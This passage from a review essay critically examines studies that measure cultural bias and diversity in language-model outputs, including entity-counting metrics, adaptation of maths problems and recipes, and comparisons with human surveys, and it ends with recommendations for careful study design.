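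The models filled in blanks instead of writing freely. In one prompt, it is 1 January and every Haitian household is cooking a certain dish. The traditional dish is a pumpkin soup that commemorates independence. Other prompts give no cultural cue, such as one where the speaker asks for an opinion on a freshly made dish. A program compared the answers with lists of Haitian items in seven categories, including food, festivals, authors and places. Wikidata supplied only one usable Haitian food, so native speakers compiled most of the lists.

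The four scores overlap only partly with MAKIEval's:

| Score | Prompts used | Calculation | Nearest measure in MAKIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | with a Haitian cue | answers on the list ÷ all answers | specificity, which divides by entities |
| Bias | without a cue | answers not on the list ÷ all answers | none |
| Diversity | with a Haitian cue | different list items named ÷ all answers on the list | diversity, a plain count of entities from any country |
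| Variation | with a Haitian cue | different answers to one prompt ÷ 10 | none |

"Bias" is a strong word for what the second score measures. If the list leaves out spaghetti, a common breakfast in Haiti, a model that answers "spaghetti" to a prompt with no cue counts as biased.

The medium model had lower bias and higher specificity in most categories, especially food, authors and music groups. The large model had higher diversity, especially for food, places and political figures. Clervilsson and Guo conclude that the medium model gives fitting answers more consistently but from a narrower set, while the large model draws on a broader set when it gives a Haitian answer.

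The formula alone could produce this trade-off, because dividing by the number of mentions favours the smaller sample. Suppose each model gives 100 answers about food. The medium model names Haitian dishes 80 times, covering 20 different dishes, and the large model names them 20 times, covering 10. Diversity is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, for the medium model and 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, for the large one. The large model looks twice as diverse, although it named half as many different Haitian dishes. Rarefying the two sets of Haitian answers before calculating diversity would show whether the large model's range is broader.

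The medium model did best on music groups and authors, and worst on festivals and places. It often misdescribed festivals, which suggests a gap in its knowledge. Its low scores for places are harder to interpret, because the program accepted only exact matches. Models often wrote "Port-au-Prince", which names the right city but in French rather than the Creole "Potoprens". Spelling can also inflate variation, since *griyo*, a dish of fried pork, also appeared as "griot" and "grio". The researchers corrected such cases by hand where they could, and found that these small decisions changed the scores substantially.

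For comparison, Clervilsson and Guo translated the prompts without a cultural cue into French and tested the medium model on French food, music groups and places. The model generally scored higher on specificity and diversity for France than for Haiti. The Creole prompts produced slightly more bias for food and much more for places. For music groups, the Creole prompts produced no measurable bias, while the French ones sometimes produced the Korean band BTS. The researchers suggest that the model may associate Haiti mainly with local musicians and France with global culture. A simpler explanation is that Creole is a much stronger cue, because nearly everyone who writes it is Haitian, whereas people speak French in dozens of countries.

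The comparison probably favours France. Native speakers compiled the Haitian lists of food and music groups, but ChatGPT compiled the French ones. Language models tend to name the same famous items, so ChatGPT's list is likely to match Mistral's answers better than a list written by people. The definition of specificity also requires prompts to name the culture, but the French prompts, as described, did not.

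### Sixty maths problems and a shortage of names

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato examine a task that teachers already give to models. They cite RAND surveys in which the share of English, maths and science teachers who use AI for planning or teaching rose from 25% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

Researchers gave 60 maths problems in English to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told each model to act as an elementary school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy, translate the problem into one of seven languages and adapt it to the pupils' culture. It did not specify what to change.

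The problems contain 309 mentions of entities, which here include things like jobs and currencies. Three models adapted each mention into seven languages, giving 6,489 pairs of original and adapted mentions. GPT-4.1 located each entity in the translation. An annotator then checked the result and recorded whether the adapting model had kept the entity, replaced it with a local equivalent, made it more general, turned it into another type of thing or left it out. A second annotator labelled 15% of the pairs, and the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.86).

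Models replaced 96% of personal names and 87% of foods with local equivalents, but they left other details unchanged, including school grades. Every translation kept "third-graders", although a Pakistani child of that age is in Class 3.

All three models took the same action on 62.5% of the entities, and agreed on both the action and the result for 33.5%. For example, all three might replace Sarah with an Italian name, but one might choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. When they agreed on the action, the results matched 53.7% of the time. That figure includes entities that all three kept, where the results nearly always match, so agreement on replacements is probably lower.

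Suchdev and Lovato do not treat this disagreement as a fault in itself, since Giulia, Sofia and Chiara are all good names for an Italian girl. They are more concerned that each model keeps reusing the same few items. To measure this, they calculated the entropy of the English items in each category and subtracted it from the entropy of the adapted items, which they first translated back into English with Google Translate. They measured entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms), so losing one bit halves the effective number of items. If eight problems about eight different children become four about Sofia and four about Marco, entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, and the effective number of names falls from eight to two.

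Entropy fell for all 21 combinations of language and model, by 0.21 bits on average, and only two of the confidence intervals included zero. It fell far more for personal names, by 2.64 bits. The problems mention people 56 times. If all 56 names were different, a drop of that size would leave as much variety as about nine equally common names.

The average gives equal weight to 26 categories, so names alone account for about half of the overall loss. The evidence for other categories is much weaker. Life events, such as weddings, had the second-largest loss at 0.59 bits, but this figure is based on five mentions. The models also left 93% of life events unchanged, so much of that loss may come from translating the text back into English, for example if "wedding" and "marriage" both returned as "marriage". Clothing showed a tiny gain.

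A loss of variety can also be correct. Entropy for money fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but a Pakistani exercise should use rupees throughout, even if the English problems mix dollars, cents and dollar signs.

One might expect the loss to be worst in languages with the least text online. The published results, averaged over the three models, do not show this:

| Country | Language | Average loss of entropy (bits) |
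|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Urdu | 0.28 |
| Pakistan | Sindhi | 0.26 |
| India | Bengali | 0.22 |
| India | Hindi | 0.19 |
| India | Punjabi | 0.17 |
| Italy | Italian | 0.18 |
| Italy | Sicilian | 0.14 |

In each country, the language with the fewest resources lost the least variety. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and inconsistent spelling in Sicilian or Sindhi could have been counted as variety, as it was in Haitian Creole. Still, the table provides no evidence that repetition is mainly a problem in less-resourced languages.

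The study has no human baseline for adaptation. The researchers picked the 60 problems to cover 52 types of cultural item, so the originals were unusually varied. The models also adapted each problem separately, without access to the names they had already used. A teacher adapting all 60 would probably notice using the name Sofia for the tenth time, and a model given the whole set at once might too.

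### An egg hunt at Eid

One of the problems involves an Easter egg hunt. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned this into an egg-searching competition at Eid, the Muslim festival, although hunting for eggs is not part of Eid.

An entity measure evaluates each item separately, so it can miss a mistake in how they are combined. Eid is a suitable replacement for Easter in Pakistan, and eggs are ordinary items, but putting the two together is a mistake here. A better adaptation would also change the activity. For example, a question about how many eggs each child found could become one about how much *eidi*, the money that adults give children at Eid, each child received, without changing the arithmetic.

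Suchdev and Lovato's other main example of a cultural error is probably not an error. They report that when the prompt asked for content in Bengali for pupils in India, models used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 cases. But *taka* is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee, and it appears on Indian banknotes. Translating the word back into English hides this second meaning. Neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though they consulted colleagues about unclear cases. Unless the models used the Bangladeshi currency sign, most of the 77 answers may be what a teacher in Kolkata would write.

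### Jamaican couscous

Adapting a recipe means changing it enough to suit another cuisine while keeping it recognisable as the same dish. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) tested whether models, like people, change a dish more when the new country is culturally further from the original one.

The human recipes come from a dataset that the same researchers built for *Crossing Boundaries* (2025). The dataset covers 500 dishes, each linked to a home country, with recipes from English-language websites. For Moroccan couscous, it has 167 Moroccan recipes and 426 versions whose titles name one of 35 countries. One Jamaican version includes pineapple and jerk seasoning. The researchers then asked eight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, to write recipes for the same pairs of dish and country.

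They measured novelty with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. In its simplest form, it is

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

where p is a word's share of the home recipes, q is its share of the new recipe and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. Suppose that the home recipes consist half of "couscous" and half of "lamb", and the new one half of "couscous" and half of "pineapple". The divergence is 0.5.

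Carichon and colleagues derived five scores from this idea and correlated each with four measures of distance between countries, based on geography, language, religion and answers to a survey of values:

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with distance, human recipes | Models' recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surprise | pairs of words not found together in the home recipes | 0.16 to 0.27 | reversed in all eight models |
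| Difference | share of home recipes that are unusually far from the new one | 0.10 to 0.17 | reversed, or negligible in the Gemma models |
| Uniqueness | divergence from the home recipes as a whole | 0.09 to 0.17 | same direction but much weaker |
| Divergent surprise | change in which words appear near each other | 0.06 to 0.15 | weaker, and reversed in two models |
| Newness | words that become much more or less prominent | −0.07 to 0.00 | similar or slightly stronger |

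The models' changes mostly do not correlate with cultural distance, but people's changes correlate with it only weakly. Even the highest correlation, 0.27, means that distance accounts for about 7% of the variation in that score.

The models' recipes also differed more from the home recipes than people's did, even when the prompt asked for the home country's own version. This may explain much of the missing correlation, because the difference score cannot exceed 1. When prompts asked for something creative, both Qwen models scored at least 0.995. A Qwen recipe for a neighbouring country already differs from nearly every home recipe, so a recipe for a distant country can hardly score higher. Gemma 2 scored between 0.66 and 0.82, which left room for higher scores, and the Gemma models were the ones that did not show the reversal.

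Carichon and colleagues applied a high penalty of 1.4 for repeated tokens, which probably contributed to the extra novelty. The penalty discourages a model from reusing words, including the ingredients it has just listed. That would push its vocabulary away from that of ordinary recipes, which repeat many words. It could also explain why the models often failed to use their listed ingredients in the instructions. Rerunning the test without the penalty would show how much of the extra novelty comes from the models themselves.

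The ingredients give more direct evidence. When people wrote a recipe from a dish's home country, they kept nearly all the ingredients in the reference recipes. The six models that followed instructions well kept 67% to 87%, depending on the model and region, and all six kept the least for the Middle East. Human adaptations also stayed closest to the dish's home cuisine, while the models' adaptations moved towards the cuisine of the new country. For example, one model's Jamaican couscous has mostly Jamaican ingredients and few Moroccan ones.

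Models also put the wrong country in between 15% and 40% of the titles, even when the prompt named the right one. They often substituted a better-known neighbour, such as Morocco for Tunisia or China for Taiwan.

Supplying real recipes may not solve the problem. In *Culinary Crossroads*, Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues gave models recipes from the target cuisine and found that the models relied too heavily on a limited part of this material each time.

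A serious weakness of the human baseline is that nobody knows who wrote the recipes. A "Jamaican" couscous recipe on an English-language website could come from a cook in Ohio with no connection to Jamaica. The comparison therefore shows that models adapt dishes differently from people who post recipes in English, but not whether they adapt them differently from Jamaicans.

### Replacing the visible items

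An egg hunt at Eid is an example of what Bhatt and colleagues call templated localisation, in which a model inserts local names and objects into a generic story. In holistic localisation, the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. In the children's stories they studied, a phrase about a school with a local-sounding name recurred for 163 nationalities. One South Korean school was oddly named after the hanbok, a traditional garment.

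A suitable item can also bring a stereotype with it. Clervilsson and Guo had the medium Mistral model write stories about characters who eat a particular dish, then extract the adjectives that best described each character. Typical adjectives included "hardworking", "resilient" and "desperate" for Haitian dishes, and "delicate", "nostalgic" and "gourmet" for French ones. Using the same model for both steps could exaggerate the pattern, but the researchers found broadly the same pattern in their own reading.

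*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) summarises TALES, a study in which 108 people from 71 regions of India examined 540 generated stories. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and the rate was higher in languages with fewer resources. When the researchers turned the errors into questions, the models often knew the facts they had failed to use in the stories, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause of the errors.

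Models changed too little when adapting maths problems, leaving an Easter custom in place, and too much when adapting recipes, where they dropped the couscous. This is partly because the tasks differ. A maths problem is a complete text whose numbers must stay the same, so the safest approach is to swap a few words. The recipe prompt gives only the name of a dish, so the model has no original recipe to preserve.

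Adaptation made the maths problems more uniform, while the models' recipes were more novel than people's. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because novelty here means distance from the home recipes, not variety among the new ones. If a model added jerk seasoning and pineapple to every dish it adapted for Jamaica, each recipe would be far from its original, but all of them would taste much the same.

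## Can these metrics show that a model is culturally biased?

People who call a model culturally biased can mean several things. One country's items may dominate when the prompt names no country. The model may portray some countries more narrowly than others, for example by giving Italians forty dishes and Indians one. It may get things wrong, as with the egg hunt at Eid, or it may describe people in a demeaning way. A model can have any of these faults without the others, and entity scores are much better at detecting some of them:

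| Claim | Closest measure | What else a study needs |
|---|---|---|
| One country's items dominate by default | share of entities from each country with neutral prompts | a standard for what a fair share would be |
| Some countries get narrower portrayals | diversity, country by country | texts by people from each country, and similar database coverage |
| Items are wrong | specificity, which catches some foreign items | judges who know the culture |
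| Portrayals demean | none | people who read the whole text |

### What would a fair default be?

MAKIEval's neutral prompts come closest to testing which cultures a model defaults to. In response to these prompts, Llama 3.1 named some American items in all 13 languages, and some Chinese and Italian items in 12. The shares of Canadian, Australian and Nigerian items were 0 in every language.

A country can score 0 because the model leaves it out, because Wikidata lists few things as coming from it, or because little of what its people eat and wear originated there. It would therefore be odd to conclude that the model is as biased against Canada as against Nigeria. Zhao and colleagues seem right to conclude that the pattern is more complex than a general bias towards Western culture.

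*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* also interprets its bias score cautiously. The score counts answers that are missing from the paper's Haitian lists. Because those answers could come from many cultures, the paper calls the result "non-target-cultural bias" rather than Western bias.

A claim about dominance also needs a standard, since some country has to come first. *DiSCo* (2026) uses equality. It has models choose between options from 12 cultures, and corrects for how often each culture appears as an option:

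share for a culture = its selection rate ÷ sum of all the cultures' selection rates

The selection rate is the number of times the model chose a culture's option, divided by the number of times that option appeared. Suppose there were only two cultures, and a model chose Italy's option in 50 of 100 appearances and India's in 10 of 50. The rates would be 50% and 20%, so Italy's share of their sum would be 71%.

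*DiSCo* then measures how unequal the 12 shares are, using the Gini coefficient and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares. This divergence is ln 12 minus the Shannon entropy of the shares, so it contains the same information as Hill-Shannon diversity. For example, a divergence of 0.69 corresponds to an effective number of six cultures out of 12.

Equal shares are easy to define, but they are probably not ideal. If India were one of the 12 cultures, a model answering in Hindi would have to choose each of the other 11 as often as India. A researcher could instead base the expected shares on each country's population, or on what people write when they answer in the same language. A model might pass one of these tests and fail another.

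*DiSCo* also measures whether the default persists when the prompt includes a location and a request for something that suits local preferences. A default that persists is more serious than one that disappears when the user adds a single local word, as defaults often did in the tests by Veselovsky and colleagues.

### Narrow, mistaken and demeaning portrayals

Narrow portrayals are relevant to both stereotyping and erasure, which researchers usually list as separate harms. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines stereotyping as reflecting beliefs about what certain groups are like, and erasure as failing to recognise people or attributes that belong to a group. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that the two often occur together, because a stereotype hides the variety within a group.

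Counting the distinct items in a model's answers can reveal repetition that an accuracy test would miss. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) gives the example of models that kept naming seblak, a spicy dish of softened crackers, when asked about West Java in Indonesia. Each answer may be correct, so a model could get full marks for accuracy even if it named only one dish for the whole region.

Country-level scores can miss a bias towards one region. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South tested image generators. When a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, asked for a bride in an Indian marriage, the results showed only North Indian ceremonies.

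The most common failure participants found was that models drew culturally significant objects incorrectly. *Going PLACES* classes this as erasure, although it could also count as a simple mistake, so studies that report "erasure" may be measuring different things.

Participants also asked for everyday scenes from where they live, such as streets, homes and workplaces, and the models showed poverty and dirt. An entity score would not detect this in a text, because it would count a street the same way whether or not the text described it as full of rubbish.

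Entity scores describe only what a system does, so showing that a portrayal causes harm requires separate evidence. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a system's behaviour, such as characterising a group, and its effects on people, and they define representational harms as the effects.

### Four dinners in India

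A model can score high on these metrics without portraying a culture well, as the following example shows. Suppose four models each write 500 texts in English and 500 in Hindi about a person from India having dinner, and each text mentions one dish. Assume that Wikidata has every dish in both languages and lists a country for each.

- The biryani model always serves biryani.
- The variety model serves 40 Indian dishes in English and 40 different Indian dishes in Hindi.
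- The pizza model always serves pizza.
- The household model serves 30 dishes in each language, in the mixture that real families eat. Eighteen are Indian and 12 are foreign, such as pasta. Twenty of the 30 appear in both languages.

For the household model, specificity is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. The two languages share 20 of their 40 distinct dishes (30 + 30 − 20), so consensus is 0.5.

| Model | Diversity in each language | Specificity | Consensus |
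|---|---|---|---|
| Biryani | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variety | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Household | 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The biryani model's output is purely stereotypical, but it gets the maximum score for specificity and consensus. The household model is the most realistic, but it doesn't rank first on any score. Granularity doesn't distinguish the four models, because they all name particular dishes and would score 1.

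It is better to read the scores together. A specificity of 1 with a diversity of 1 suggests a stereotype, and a specificity of 0 suggests that the model ignored the country. Veselovsky and colleagues found a milder version of the biryani model when they stated the user's country.

However, no combination of the scores can show that the household model is more realistic than the variety model, because the scores don't measure how often Indian families eat foreign food. If a survey found that 60% of the different dishes families cook are Indian, the ideal specificity would be 0.6, and the variety model's score of 1 would be too high.

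Bias against India involves a comparison with other countries, so even the biryani model's scores don't establish it. The model is equally narrow for both countries if it gives Italians nothing but pizza, but it portrays India more narrowly than Italy if it gives them forty dishes. Any of the four models could also describe the person at dinner as backward and still get the same scores.

### What matters to people in nine countries

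For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries to find out what they would want a description of their culture to include. The survey ran from September 2024 to January 2025.

*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with survey answers from nine countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The survey had 4,132 respondents in these countries. The comparison leaves out the United States, the United Arab Emirates and both African countries in the survey.

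Respondents described in their own words which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 categories, called facets. The researchers checked 258 answers and found that 97% of the labels were right. Some of the results were:

| Facet | India | France | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 48.4% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
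| Social practices and customs | 15.8% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Cuisine | 1.4% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Performance and art | 3.3% | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| Fashion and style | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Five of MAKIEval's six topics fall under three facets of culture: cuisine, fashion, and performance and art, which includes music and literature. The sixth topic, transportation, has no facet of its own. The three facets together account for less than 15% of people's answers. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a test can look cross-cultural while covering only one narrow part of culture, and MAKIEval seems to be an example.

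The percentages for India correspond exactly to one label for each of the 514 respondents, seven of whom got the label "cuisine". Someone who mentioned both temples and food would therefore have counted under only one of them, so the figures do not mean that Indians don't care about food.

Temples count as architecture, even if the respondent was thinking of religion. In another question in the same survey, 57% of Indian respondents chose religion or tradition as one of the three social identities most important to their culture. But only 10% of their open-ended answers got the label "religious rituals". The Indian sample was also not typical of the country, since people answered in English and 70% were under 35.

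To get the model data for the comparison, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country and ran each prompt five times, which produced 425 answers per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then recorded every facet that each answer mentioned.

The models' answers spread attention much more evenly than people's answers did. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no significant trend. A trend is hard to detect with only nine countries. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because Gemini models wrote the prompts and labelled both sets of answers.

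The models' errors followed nearly the same pattern. For each country and facet, Van Liemt and colleagues subtracted the human share from the model's share, which gave 99 differences per model. The correlations between the models' differences were 0.971, 0.977 and 0.968. (The abstract gives all three as above 0.97, which is slightly too high for one pair.) They conclude that the models share a bias from their training, and that switching from one to another would hardly help.

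Much of this correlation could come from the subtraction. Suppose two unrelated models each give every facet about 9% of their attention, while people give architecture 45% and cuisine 7%. Both models are then about 36 points too low on architecture and about two points too high on cuisine. Their errors match because the researchers compared both with the same lopsided human figures.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the average human shares. If two models varied independently by about two percentage points around an even split, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.97, even though the models had only their roughly even coverage in common.

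The method also encourages models to cover everything, because many of the prompts asked them to tell the user everything they knew about a country, and the program recorded every facet they mentioned. People instead said what mattered most, and each person got one label. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge the difference in prompts and defend theirs as realistic requests. Such prompts are reasonable for studying what users read, but they weaken the comparison with people's priorities.

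A better way to test whether the models have the same bias would be to ask them the survey question, label both sets of answers in the same way, and compare the models' shares directly before subtracting anything. The models may well be alike, since the average correlation was still 0.82 when the researchers calculated it separately for each facet, although it was only 0.35 for events.

### Is food like currency?

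*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how a model's knowledge of different countries fits together. It tests eight models on 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. The idea comes from *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), which called for tests of whether systems can deal with cultural variation as well as whether they know facts.

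*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a summary from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method. For each domain, the researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then calculate how similar the model's answers are across countries and put the results in a grid.

The grid's effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in it. Its spectral gap ratio is higher when the countries are more alike.

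Both depend on the grid's eigenvalues. The effective rank usually combines them in the same way as the Vendi score, and a spectral gap is usually the difference between the two largest. A simplified example with four countries gives the following results:

| Invented pattern | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap | Real domain of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give the same answer | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | house numbers |
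| Each has its own answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | currency |
| Two pairs, each with its own answer | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | religion |
| Any two countries are half alike | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 2 | food |

Food and currency both take many forms, but countries share staples such as rice and have dishes in common with their neighbours, while currencies overlap very little. According to MBZUAI, all eight models group food with currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models learn national food as a set of separate, stereotyped labels.

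The summary is not quite consistent on this point, because it also reports that GPT-2, a small and very old model, treated countries as alike in every domain. If GPT-2 was one of the eight models, it grouped food with currency only because it grouped everything together.

The human evidence is also limited. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Unlike the models, they placed convenience foods among the domains that vary least. But they placed national dishes, along with currency, among those that vary most, and here they seem to agree with the models. A single ranking can't show whether people think of countries as falling into groups with similar food.

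If models do learn food as a list of labels, that would raise their specificity. A model that gives each of 170 countries a single dish, unique to that country, would have a specificity of 1 for all of them.

The researchers also tested whether their spectral measure predicts how well models perform on a practical task. Six models recommended recipes to a user simulated by GPT-4o, based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had done well on the spectral measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they do well on older tests of factual knowledge.

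An automated judge scored these conversations, and seven of the volunteers ranked a sample similarly. But the volunteers found the recipes repetitive, and many were small variations on one dish. A model can therefore score relatively well on the spectral measure while offering a narrow range of dishes, which a simple count would detect. All the tests were in English, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the leading commercial models also treat food like currency.

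### In defence of counting

Entity scores have practical advantages over both of these methods. A researcher can rerun MAKIEval's prompts on a new model in 13 languages without recruiting anyone, while the Google study depended on a survey of thousands of people. Because the procedure stays the same, researchers can also use it to check whether an update has made a model more repetitive.

Zhao and colleagues also offer their scores as descriptions rather than a ranking, writing that MAKIEval is not a "prescriptive benchmark". This is a good answer to the objection that the household model doesn't come first on anything, because the scores aren't meant to show which model is best.

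But their paper does not always treat the scores this way. Its introduction suggests that people describing life in their own region give more detail, mention more things, choose more local ones and stay consistent across languages. It contrasts an English speaker who says only that Chinese people eat noodles in the morning with a Chinese speaker who mentions fried dough sticks, soy milk and millet porridge.

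On this view, high scores are a sign of native knowledge. The example is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not collect texts from people to test it. Their abstract also reports "stronger cultural awareness in English", which ranks languages by their scores.

### Does the instrument help make what it measures?

In *Language Models as Measurement Apparatus for Culture*, Chang (2026) makes the more philosophical objection that the apparatus, which includes the model, data, annotation and evaluation, helps create the cultural reality it measures. Following the theorist Karen Barad, Chang argues that each design choice draws a boundary between the culture and the instrument. Language models blur this boundary from the start because they have absorbed much of the culture that researchers use them to measure.

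Chang's examples come from film and television dialogue, but the argument also applies to entity counts. MAKIEval counts a dish as Indian food only if GPT-4o-mini recognised it as food and its Wikidata entry links it to India. A different extraction program or database would produce a somewhat different list of dishes. The Google study has the same problem, because India's priorities would look quite different if the study counted temples as religion.

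Measurement could also change the models. If a developer trained the household model to increase its specificity, the easiest way to raise the score would be to leave pasta out of the dinners it generates. Those dinners would then match the database more closely but be less like what real families eat.

The scores still aren't arbitrary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, mentions one novel so often that its answers would show little variety with any reasonable database. But researchers should explain their choices and check whether the results hold under different ones, especially when the differences between countries or languages are small.

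### What a careful study would report

A study should first state which kind of bias it is testing for and what result would count against the claim. It should then show that the differences it finds are larger than those the procedure produces by itself, which *Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the noise floor. For consensus, the comparison suggested earlier, between two batches in one language, would provide this noise floor. *Lost in Translation* found no earlier work on bias across languages that reported one.

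*Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes a related check, called persistence, for studies of values. Persistence is the change in a model's answers across meaningfully different contexts divided by the change across trivial differences in wording. For food, a researcher could replace "India" with "Peru" in the prompt, and separately replace "having dinner" with "eating dinner". If 80% of the dishes change with the country and 20% change with the wording, the ratio is 4. A ratio near 1 would mean that changing the wording affects the answers about as much as changing the country.

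Several other figures would make the results easier to interpret:

- the share of unmatched items for each country and language, since gaps in the database can look like gaps in the model
- specificity with and without the items that have no country
- the sizes of the two sets behind each consensus score, because unequal sets cannot score 1
- diversity at equal coverage, using Hill-Shannon diversity as well as the plain count
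- the same scores for texts that people from each country wrote in response to the same prompts
- judgements of whole texts by several people from different regions of each country, covering whether the items are real, suit the scene and come across as respectful

The study should also give the dates of its models and reference data, because both go out of date. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which compares models with surveys of values, notes that a model could pass all of the paper's checks and still be a poor guide to any population if people's attitudes have changed since the surveys. The same could happen with food if a model matched an old list of national dishes that few families still cook.
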